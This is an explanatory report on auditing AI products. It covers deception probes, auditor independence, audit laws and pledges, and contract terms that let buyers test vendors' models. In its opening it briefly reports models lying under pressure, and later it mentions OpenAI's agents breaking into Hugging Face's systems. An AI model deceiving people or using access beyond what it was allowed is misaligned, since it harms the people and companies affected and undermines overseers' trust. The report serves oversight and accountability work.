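Even full access helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, two of the probes did no better than chance, and more access sometimes made the results worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than the lie. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to look for, so the poor results on new kinds of lie weaken the case for access more than the high scores strengthen it. The title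 of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general point.

The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so their figures don't apply to a hospital tool or a chatbot. The probes also learned from more than 1,000 other classifiers for which the researchers knew the right answers, and few real auditors have such a collection. Many of the paper's charts show whichever of 64 runs scored best on the test set, which inflates the scores somewhat. The experiment is better evidence of which resource matters in each kind of audit than of how much of it an auditor needs.

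### Protecting the model and the test sample

Vendors fear that their weights will leak, and auditors fear that vendors will see their test items. Most arrangements for secure access protect the vendor's weights better than the auditor's test items.

| Arrangement | Protection for the vendor's model | Protection for the auditor's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Research interface to the vendor's servers | The weights stay with the vendor | The vendor can read the items |
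| Mock model, on which the auditor prepares tests for the vendor to run | The auditor never handles the real model | The vendor receives the finished test |
| Secure room at the vendor's offices | Nothing leaves the building | Weak, unless the auditor controls the computers |
| Auditor's own offline computer | Depends on the auditor's honesty | Strong |
| Secure enclave | Strong, if the safeguards work | Strong, if the safeguards work |

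A research interface can give an auditor what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. Copying is hard to prevent because, although a small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, some calculations based on the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them. The researchers therefore suggest a procedure in which the vendor can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

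Other industries already manage the risk that outside inspectors will leak sensitive information. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that forbid disclosure, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

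The completed enclave pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, described earlier, used technology meant to protect both the auditor and the vendor. It tested the model's outputs, so it is not evidence that an auditor could study a leading model's internals in the same way. For an ordinary product that fits on one machine, the offline computers used in the test on veterans' eye images are a simpler precedent.

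Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for how far readers can trust an audit of a leading AI developer. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. The researchers recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all leading developers. They recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

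### Who picks and pays the auditor

A vendor that grants deep access can attach conditions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

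Many AI assessors are small organisations that may come to depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The best evidence on whether such dependence distorts results comes from pollution audits in India.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors were already barred from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so many auditors were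 probably not taking all of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
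4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new one, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

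### Would the same reform work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. They also cannot tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. They argue that the changes support one another. An auditor whose fee is too low to cover the work will still cut corners even if assigned at random, and a plant can offer a bribe larger than a raised fee if nobody checks the readings. A government that adopted only the central pool for AI audits could not count on the same result.

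The rechecks would be easy to copy. In the city's test, a second team could relabel a random 1,000 of the 5,000 reports. If two readers each spent a minute on every report, this would take about 33 hours in total. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder to copy for the most advanced models, because it requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed.

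AI audits differ most from Gujarat's in how an auditor can mislead. Gujarat's auditors reported false measurements, which anyone with the same equipment could expose. An AI auditor who wants to please a vendor can choose easy cases or a generous definition of sepsis, then score everything honestly. A second team using the same cases and definition would get the same result, so rechecks would have to cover how the auditor chose the cases and labels as well as the scoring.

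Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. A more truthful AI audit might not lead to a better product unless the vendor faces some penalty, such as a lost sale.

A deployer that pays for its own audit avoids part of the conflict of interest, because it suffers the consequences of the system's mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite supporting research on credit ratings, which compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

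### What laws and pledges require

Most existing rules resemble Gujarat's old system.

| Measure | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who designs the test sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Auditor, using records of past hiring |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platform | Online platform | Auditor checks compliance with legal duties |
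| White House accord | AI company | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Auditor, on dates the plant knew |

New York City passed its law on automated hiring tools in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law requires an independent auditor to test a tool for bias before its first use and every year afterwards, and it requires a public summary. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation. The test compares how a tool treats different groups but does not measure whether it picks good employees, so a tool that chose applicants at random could pass.

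The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

EU audit rules depend on the type of system. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines need an independent audit every year and cannot keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act, vendors of high-risk systems assess some products themselves and need an approved outside body for others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires independent assessment in certain scenarios, according to Tech Policy Press, and leaves the developer to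 arrange it.

In the United States, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of calls from lawmakers, companies and campaigners for outside assessment. Some proposals would require audits for particular uses. Others would create a single testing organisation or private bodies to certify models. CDT thinks outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but cautions that it is still difficult to design a test that measures the right thing.

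Few of these ideas are law. Goyal and colleagues cite a September 2026 California act on chatbot companions for children as an example of the trend towards mandatory audits and similar assessments. California's earlier law on advanced models, SB 53, requires developers to report certain serious incidents, but its definition of these incidents was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require audits of companies that build the most advanced models.

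On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on safety controls that creates no new legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

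Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet its commitment with an undemanding assessment by a friendly firm. The auditor checks safety controls, so a company could also honour the accord in full without anyone measuring how accurate its product is on customers' cases.

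### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several AI companies also called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company for an extended period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees. It says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to give evaluators access during development, but that access would be of little use to a hospital that wants an error rate for a finished product.

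More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to keep embedded evaluators independent. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should also have full editorial control. A company could still choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, so the evaluator would still have an incentive to be lenient in the hope of further work.

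OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September.

Brundage and colleagues want stronger safeguards, including mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between an AI company and an auditor. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation. The researchers also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

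Auditors stand to benefit from the auditing they recommend. Desai, who recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, works for Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it argued that such evaluators were necessary. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions, all of which assess products or models, contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues. Their proposals may still be right, but an accreditation rule written by established firms could keep out cheaper competitors, such as a university team that tests a single product well.

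*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. After a harsh report, a company might not invite the evaluator to test its next model, even if nobody offered the evaluator money for a favourable one.

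Deployers can avoid that pressure when they test a product they already use, because they don't need an invitation. But a manager who chose an expensive system may not want to hear that it performs badly. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a department that had no part in the purchase draw the sample and run the audit.

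## What must the contract say?

A deployer may need the vendor's permission to test a product it already uses. The contract determines whether the deployer can run a test and publish the result, and whether a bad result has any consequence for the vendor. A buyer has the most power to negotiate these terms before it signs.

### Terms that block testing

The best-known obstacle is the DeWitt clause, a licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, his group published tests in which Oracle's database software did badly, and Oracle then began to prohibit such publication in its licences. A hospital bound by a term like this could test a prediction tool and stop using it, but it could not warn other hospitals. Some licences also forbid the test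 itself.

Bans on automated queries can also obstruct audits, even though companies write them to stop people from copying a product or overloading it. An auditor who had to paste 5,000 reports into a web page by hand, at a minute each, would need about 83 hours.

An omission in the contract can be as harmful as a ban. If the contract names a product but not a version, the vendor can replace the model without breaking the contract. A deployer that then measures a drop in accuracy cannot claim a breach.

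### What US agencies must require

The most detailed public rules on these points apply to the US government. They are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from September 30, 2025, and older contracts that they renew or extend after that date. It exempts national security systems and common products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text.

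Contracts must allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs to finish the evaluation.

OMB requires an agency to define its own test data but only recommends keeping that data from the vendor. When the system runs on the vendor's servers, the agency cannot follow the recommendation literally, because it has to send the test items to those servers to run the test.

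Another rule in the memorandum partly fills this gap. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's nonpublic inputs, or the outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Test items sent to the system are inputs, so the ban covers them. But a vendor's engineer could read the items and rewrite the system's standing instructions to suit them, which involves no training, so a careful buyer would prohibit that too.

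OMB also makes an exception that lets agencies leave the testing to vendors "when most appropriate", a phrase the memorandum does not define. Agencies must monitor such tests closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An agency short of staff could easily come to rely on this exception. A vendor that runs the test also sees the test data, which defeats the purpose of keeping it secret. The agency can limit the damage by choosing the cases itself and handing them over only after the vendor has committed to a version of the system.

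| Contract term | Status under M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Regular evaluation by the agency | Required |
| Test data that the agency defines | Required |
| No vendor access to the test data | Recommended |
| Access and time for independent tests | Required, unless the vendor does the testing |
| Freedom to share test results inside the agency | Required |
| Performance standards before a new version, or a return to the old one | Encouraged |
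| Notice before the vendor adds new features | Agencies should consider it |

The required terms make a first test possible, but an agency needs the encouraged terms to keep the result valid. An agency could meet every requirement and test a system thoroughly, and the vendor could still replace the system a month later without notice. The rule on sharing results protects only internal disclosure, so a contract could still forbid the agency from publishing its results or sharing them with a city considering the same product.

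M-25-22 binds agencies, not vendors, so a vendor has no obligations under it until the terms are in its contract. Agencies' one chance to test before then is when they compare proposals. At this stage they must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", and a vendor that refuses access can lose the sale.

In March 2024, OMB's memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, advised them to check, where feasible, that vendors were not training on the data used to test their products. Six months later, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) turned M-24-10's framework into purchasing rules. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts into line if the AI could affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 replaced the purchasing rules and has no such deadline for existing contracts, so an old contract without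 testing terms can continue until the agency renews or extends it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, has written a contract clause for language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and received more than 75 comments over the summer. The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

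The table compares GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause as described by Will and by Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

| Point | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Automated tests of the deployed system, using the government's own benchmarks | Same |
| Help with tests | Vendor must provide tools and interfaces | Vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
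| Overlap of old and new models | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Same, but weaker if another company controls the model |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | Same |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no stated limit | At most 25% of the affected order |

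The right to test the system "as deployed and configured" matters because testing the same model through a separate interface would leave out the agency's own settings. The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor's standard ban on benchmarking should therefore not prevent a government test.

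The March draft protected test items by classing the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data, which vendors could not use to train or improve their models. The government also had no duty to disclose them, so a vendor could challenge a wrong label only if the agency chose to show it the items.

Several of the vendor's duties are weaker than they look. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" to provide a new model do not guarantee the agency will get one. The vendor has seven days to report a harmful change, but the seven days start only when the vendor identifies the change, so the report may arrive after users have been affected. A vendor that never checks for a loss of accuracy may have nothing to report, so the agency's own regular tests matter more than the notice.

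The clause also sets no maximum error rate. It requires the vendor to make reasonable efforts to configure the model to answer factual questions accurately. An agency that measures a high error rate can suspend the product, but it may struggle to prove that the vendor's efforts were inadequate. If it terminates a $1 million order for cause and spends $400,000 removing the system, it can recover at most $250,000 of the removal cost from the vendor.

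Many government contractors build products on another company's model, so GSA had to decide who would be responsible for these duties. The March draft made the contractor responsible for the model company's compliance. The June draft defined four roles, such as developer and system operator, and listed separate duties to pass on to each. GSA dropped those definitions from the final clause, which requires contractors to pass its terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data for the product. When an outside company retires a model, the contractor has five business days to forward the notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

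The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It would not cover a sepsis score calculated from a fixed list of measurements. M-25-22 applies to AI more generally.

The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that uses them still has to write its own penalty for a failed test. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency and the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies, also publish clauses that buyers can adapt.

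### Pinning a version or keeping it up to date

A deployer that pins a version knows that last year's test still applies to its model, but it also gives up a year of improvements. Many hospitals still used Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, which kept their product stable even though a better one was available to them.

In the invented city that screens residents' reports for emergencies, either choice could leave more urgent reports unflagged. The city receives about 3,500 urgent reports a year, or 292 a month, and its system flags 79% of them. If an update would raise that to 85%, waiting 35 days to test it would leave about 20 more urgent reports unflagged. If the update would instead lower the rate to 74%, installing it immediately would leave about 15 more unflagged every month until somebody noticed.

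The city can't know which kind of update it has received until it runs its tests. A sensible contract therefore pins the version by default but gives the city prompt access to each new one and a short, fixed period to test it. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a system with a known vulnerability may be more dangerous than one that has lost some accuracy.

Pinning a hosted model also works only until the provider retires that version. Zava gives the example of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version dated September 29, 2025. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this version on November 30 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. Customers who had pinned the old version had 61 days to test the replacement and switch.

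Testing tools expire too. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and interface to shut down on the same day, so a customer that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests while checking a new model. The city should keep its cases, labels and scoring code on its own computers.

### A contract for the city

The city might ask its vendor for the following terms. They are a starting point, and a lawyer would need to turn them into contract language.

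1. The city, or an auditor it names, may test the installed system at any time, including with automated queries. No other agreement with the vendor limits this right.
2. The city chooses and labels the test cases. The vendor must not train or tune anything on the city's reports, and its staff may read them only with the city's permission.
3. The city may publish results with the product's name and version. It first gives the vendor 14 days to comment and publishes the reply alongside the results.
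4. The vendor records a version number with every flag. It changes the number whenever it alters the model, standing instructions, filters or hosting.
5. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any such change. It may install an urgent security fix immediately if it informs the city within a day, and the city may test the system afterwards.
6. For the first 30 days of the notice period, the vendor runs both the old and new versions on every incoming report. Dispatchers see only the old version's flags.
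7. The new version passes if, over those 30 days, it misses at most five more urgent reports than the old version and raises at most 20 more false alarms. The old version stays in use until the new one passes.
8. If the new version fails, the vendor may correct it and try once more, on new reports and at its own expense. If it fails again, or the old version is no longer available, the city may leave without penalty and recover any fees it has paid in advance.
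9. The city also tests the installed version once a year. If measured sensitivity is below 76.2%, the fee falls by 20% until the system passes a new test.
10. The vendor obtains matching terms from any company that supplies or hosts the model. Before signing, it lists any terms it could not obtain. It forwards retirement notices within five business days.

The second term bans training on any report because each one might later become a test case. The 76.2% threshold in the ninth term comes from the city's earlier test. If the vendor's claim of 80% is true, the vendor has at most about a 5% risk of losing fees by chance.

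The 20% fee reduction also gives the city a penalty it can use without finding a new supplier. Terminating a contract is slow and disruptive, and a vendor may doubt that the city would do it over a few points of accuracy.

#### Why 30 days and five reports?

In 30 days the city receives about 4,110 reports, of which about 288 are urgent. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of the urgent ones. The standard error of the difference in sensitivity is then

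√(0.10 / 288) = 0.0186, or about 1.9 percentage points.

The city wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that is really 5 points worse. It should therefore accept a measured drop of at most 5 − 1.645 × 1.86 = 1.9 points. That equals 5.6 of 288 reports, which the contract rounds down to five.

An equally good version would still exceed that limit about 15% of the time, so the vendor gets another attempt. The contract requires the vendor to correct the version first, because resubmitting a bad version unchanged would nearly double its chance of passing.

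A 15-day overlap, the minimum in GSA's clause for minor versions, would give the city only about 144 urgent reports. A limit strict enough to offer the same protection would reject an equally good version about four times in ten. The city could accept more risk for minor changes or add older labelled reports to the comparison, though the vendor might already have learned from them.

The limit on false alarms stops a version from passing just by flagging everything. The present system raises about 190 false alarms in 30 days, so 20 more is an increase of about a tenth.

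The comparison needs much less labelling than the yearly test. A report that both versions flag, or that neither flags, adds equally to each version's misses or false alarms, so the dispatchers need to label only the reports on which the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 5% of the reports, the dispatchers have 206 to read. If two readers each spend a minute on every report, they need about seven hours in total, compared with 137 hours for all 4,110. The readers should not know which version flagged a report.

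The comparison shows whether an update made the system worse, but not whether the system still catches 80% of urgent reports. It also includes only about 29 urgent reports in Spanish, too few to detect anything but a very large change, so dispatchers should keep reading every Spanish report.

#### What if the old model disappears?

The schedule becomes tight when the vendor depends on another company's model. If that company gives 61 days' notice, as in Anthropic's case, and the vendor takes a week to forward the announcement, 54 days remain. Collecting reports and labelling the disagreements takes about 35 days, leaving about 19. That is not enough for another 30-day run if the new version fails.

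The city therefore needs a plan for working without the system. It receives about 137 reports a day, which a dispatcher could read in a little over two hours. A hospital whose tool recalculates every patient's risk every 15 minutes has no such simple alternative. It might instead require a longer overlap, or a model it can run on its own computers.

### Vendors' objections

Contractors commented at length on GSA's drafts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell to the federal government, so it has an interest in lighter duties, but some of the practical points in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) are hard to dismiss.

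The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model. The coalition's main complaint was that many contractors do not control the model they sell. It said that a contractor using another company's model often learns about a change only from published release notes, and that the large model companies offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate. It wanted contractors to owe notice only of changes they knew about or could reasonably have discovered.

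That limit on blame is fair, but it doesn't help a deployer whose system has stopped working properly. The contractor chooses the model and can at least compare suppliers' notice periods first. The contract can also let the city leave without penalty if an unannounced change makes the system fail its test, even though the contractor did nothing wrong.

The coalition proposed another solution, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with the model companies and publish a list of those it had accepted, from which contractors could choose. This seems more practical than expecting hundreds of contractors to make the same request separately. Groups of cities or hospitals could negotiate jointly in the same way.

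Model companies also resisted having duties passed to them. Will quotes Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, which publishes models that others can download: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A company that has released a model for anyone to run may not know who is using it, so it cannot notify users individually. But the contractor can keep its own copy of such a model and easily pin it. GSA's final clause limits the duties passed on to subcontractors that handle government data.

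#### Trade secrets and security

The June draft would have required contractors to document, among other things, how a model makes decisions and how it was tested for bias. The coalition objected that only the model's developer has this information and that much of it is proprietary. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft already exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements.

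This objection has little force against the city's terms, which require only black-box access and a version number. The city can tell from the version number that something changed without learning how the product works. If the yearly test kept showing that the system misses Spanish reports, the city could ask separately for the access it needs to find out why.

Vendors may also worry that thousands of test queries will slow the service for other customers, or that someone could use them to copy the model. The city's main tests add no unusual queries, because they score flags the system has already raised and run a new version on ordinary traffic. For other tests, the contract could set a generous daily limit on queries. Requiring permission for each test would be worse, because it would warn the vendor that a test was coming.

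The coalition had a better case on deleting data. The June draft required contractors to delete all government data, including every backup, when a contract ended. Companies usually keep backups on a fixed cycle and cannot easily remove one customer's files from them. The law may also require companies to keep some records. The city could let backups expire on their normal schedule if the vendor does not open them in the meantime. That would still protect test items, as long as the ban on training outlasts the contract.

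#### Cost and the pace of updates

Running two versions for 30 days adds about 8% to the yearly cost of processing reports. That is modest for one update a year, but four updates would raise the yearly cost by about a third. A vendor that adjusts its standing instructions every week could not run a separate 30-day comparison for each adjustment.

The vendor could instead collect its changes into two or three releases a year, with security fixes as the only exception. Customers would wait longer for small improvements, but dispatchers would have fewer changes to get used to. The vendor might reasonably charge for the second version's computing costs, since the city asked for the comparison. If the contract doesn't set the price, though, the vendor could prevent the testing by charging a high fee.

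A vendor with thousands of customers may have to maintain many versions at once if each customer can keep an old version until a new one passes that customer's test. The contract could limit this by requiring the vendor to support only the current and previous versions, each for a stated period. Customers with similar enough cases could also share a test, although the pooled result might hide a problem at one of them.

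#### Standards that no product can meet

The June draft required language models to be "truthful". The coalition objected that no available model could guarantee this, and that contractors could be liable for errors inherent in the technology. GSA's final clause calls for reasonable efforts instead.

Neither wording gives an auditor much to test, because a single false answer breaks an absolute promise of truth, while a product with many false answers might still satisfy a promise of effort. A rate measured on the buyer's own cases avoids both problems. The vendor in the city's example had already advertised a sensitivity of at least 80%, so the contract only requires the vendor to meet its own figure, with an allowance for chance.

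The coalition also wanted a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a failure before any liability began. That would be reasonable if the city can stop relying on the system in the meantime. GSA's final wording gives agencies more freedom than that, since they can suspend a model at any time and test it on any factor they choose. A vendor has reason to fear arbitrary suspension, so fixing the measure and the pass mark in advance protects the vendor as well as the buyer.

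### How often do buyers obtain such terms?

There are no good figures on how often buyers obtain these rights or use them. The coalition says the large model companies do not negotiate, but it is an interested party and gives no numbers. Its statement is also about contractors, who may have less influence than a large final customer.

GSA's experience suggests that even a very large buyer has to compromise. After industry objected, GSA softened the duty to provide testing tools, replaced the absolute standard of truthfulness and capped the cost of removal. But it kept the government's right to run its own benchmarks on the deployed system, as well as the 30-day and 15-day evaluation periods. Vendors seem more willing to accept tests than open-ended liability for the results, although the clause is new and it is too early to tell whether agencies will run the tests.

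A small buyer may not be able to get the same terms. Zava recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause into private contracts, but warns buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. That power also depends on the seller. A city may be one of a start-up's largest customers but an insignificant customer of a leading model company.

A buyer that can't obtain everything should put the right to test and publish first, followed by version numbers and notice. With those, it can at least discover that a product has become worse and tell others. Penalties are less useful without them, because the buyer can't prove a failure it has no way to measure. Before signing, the buyer can try out its negotiated rights, as Zava suggests, by running a real test on the installed system during the trial period. A vendor that can't make the test work while it still hopes for a sale probably won't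 do so later.
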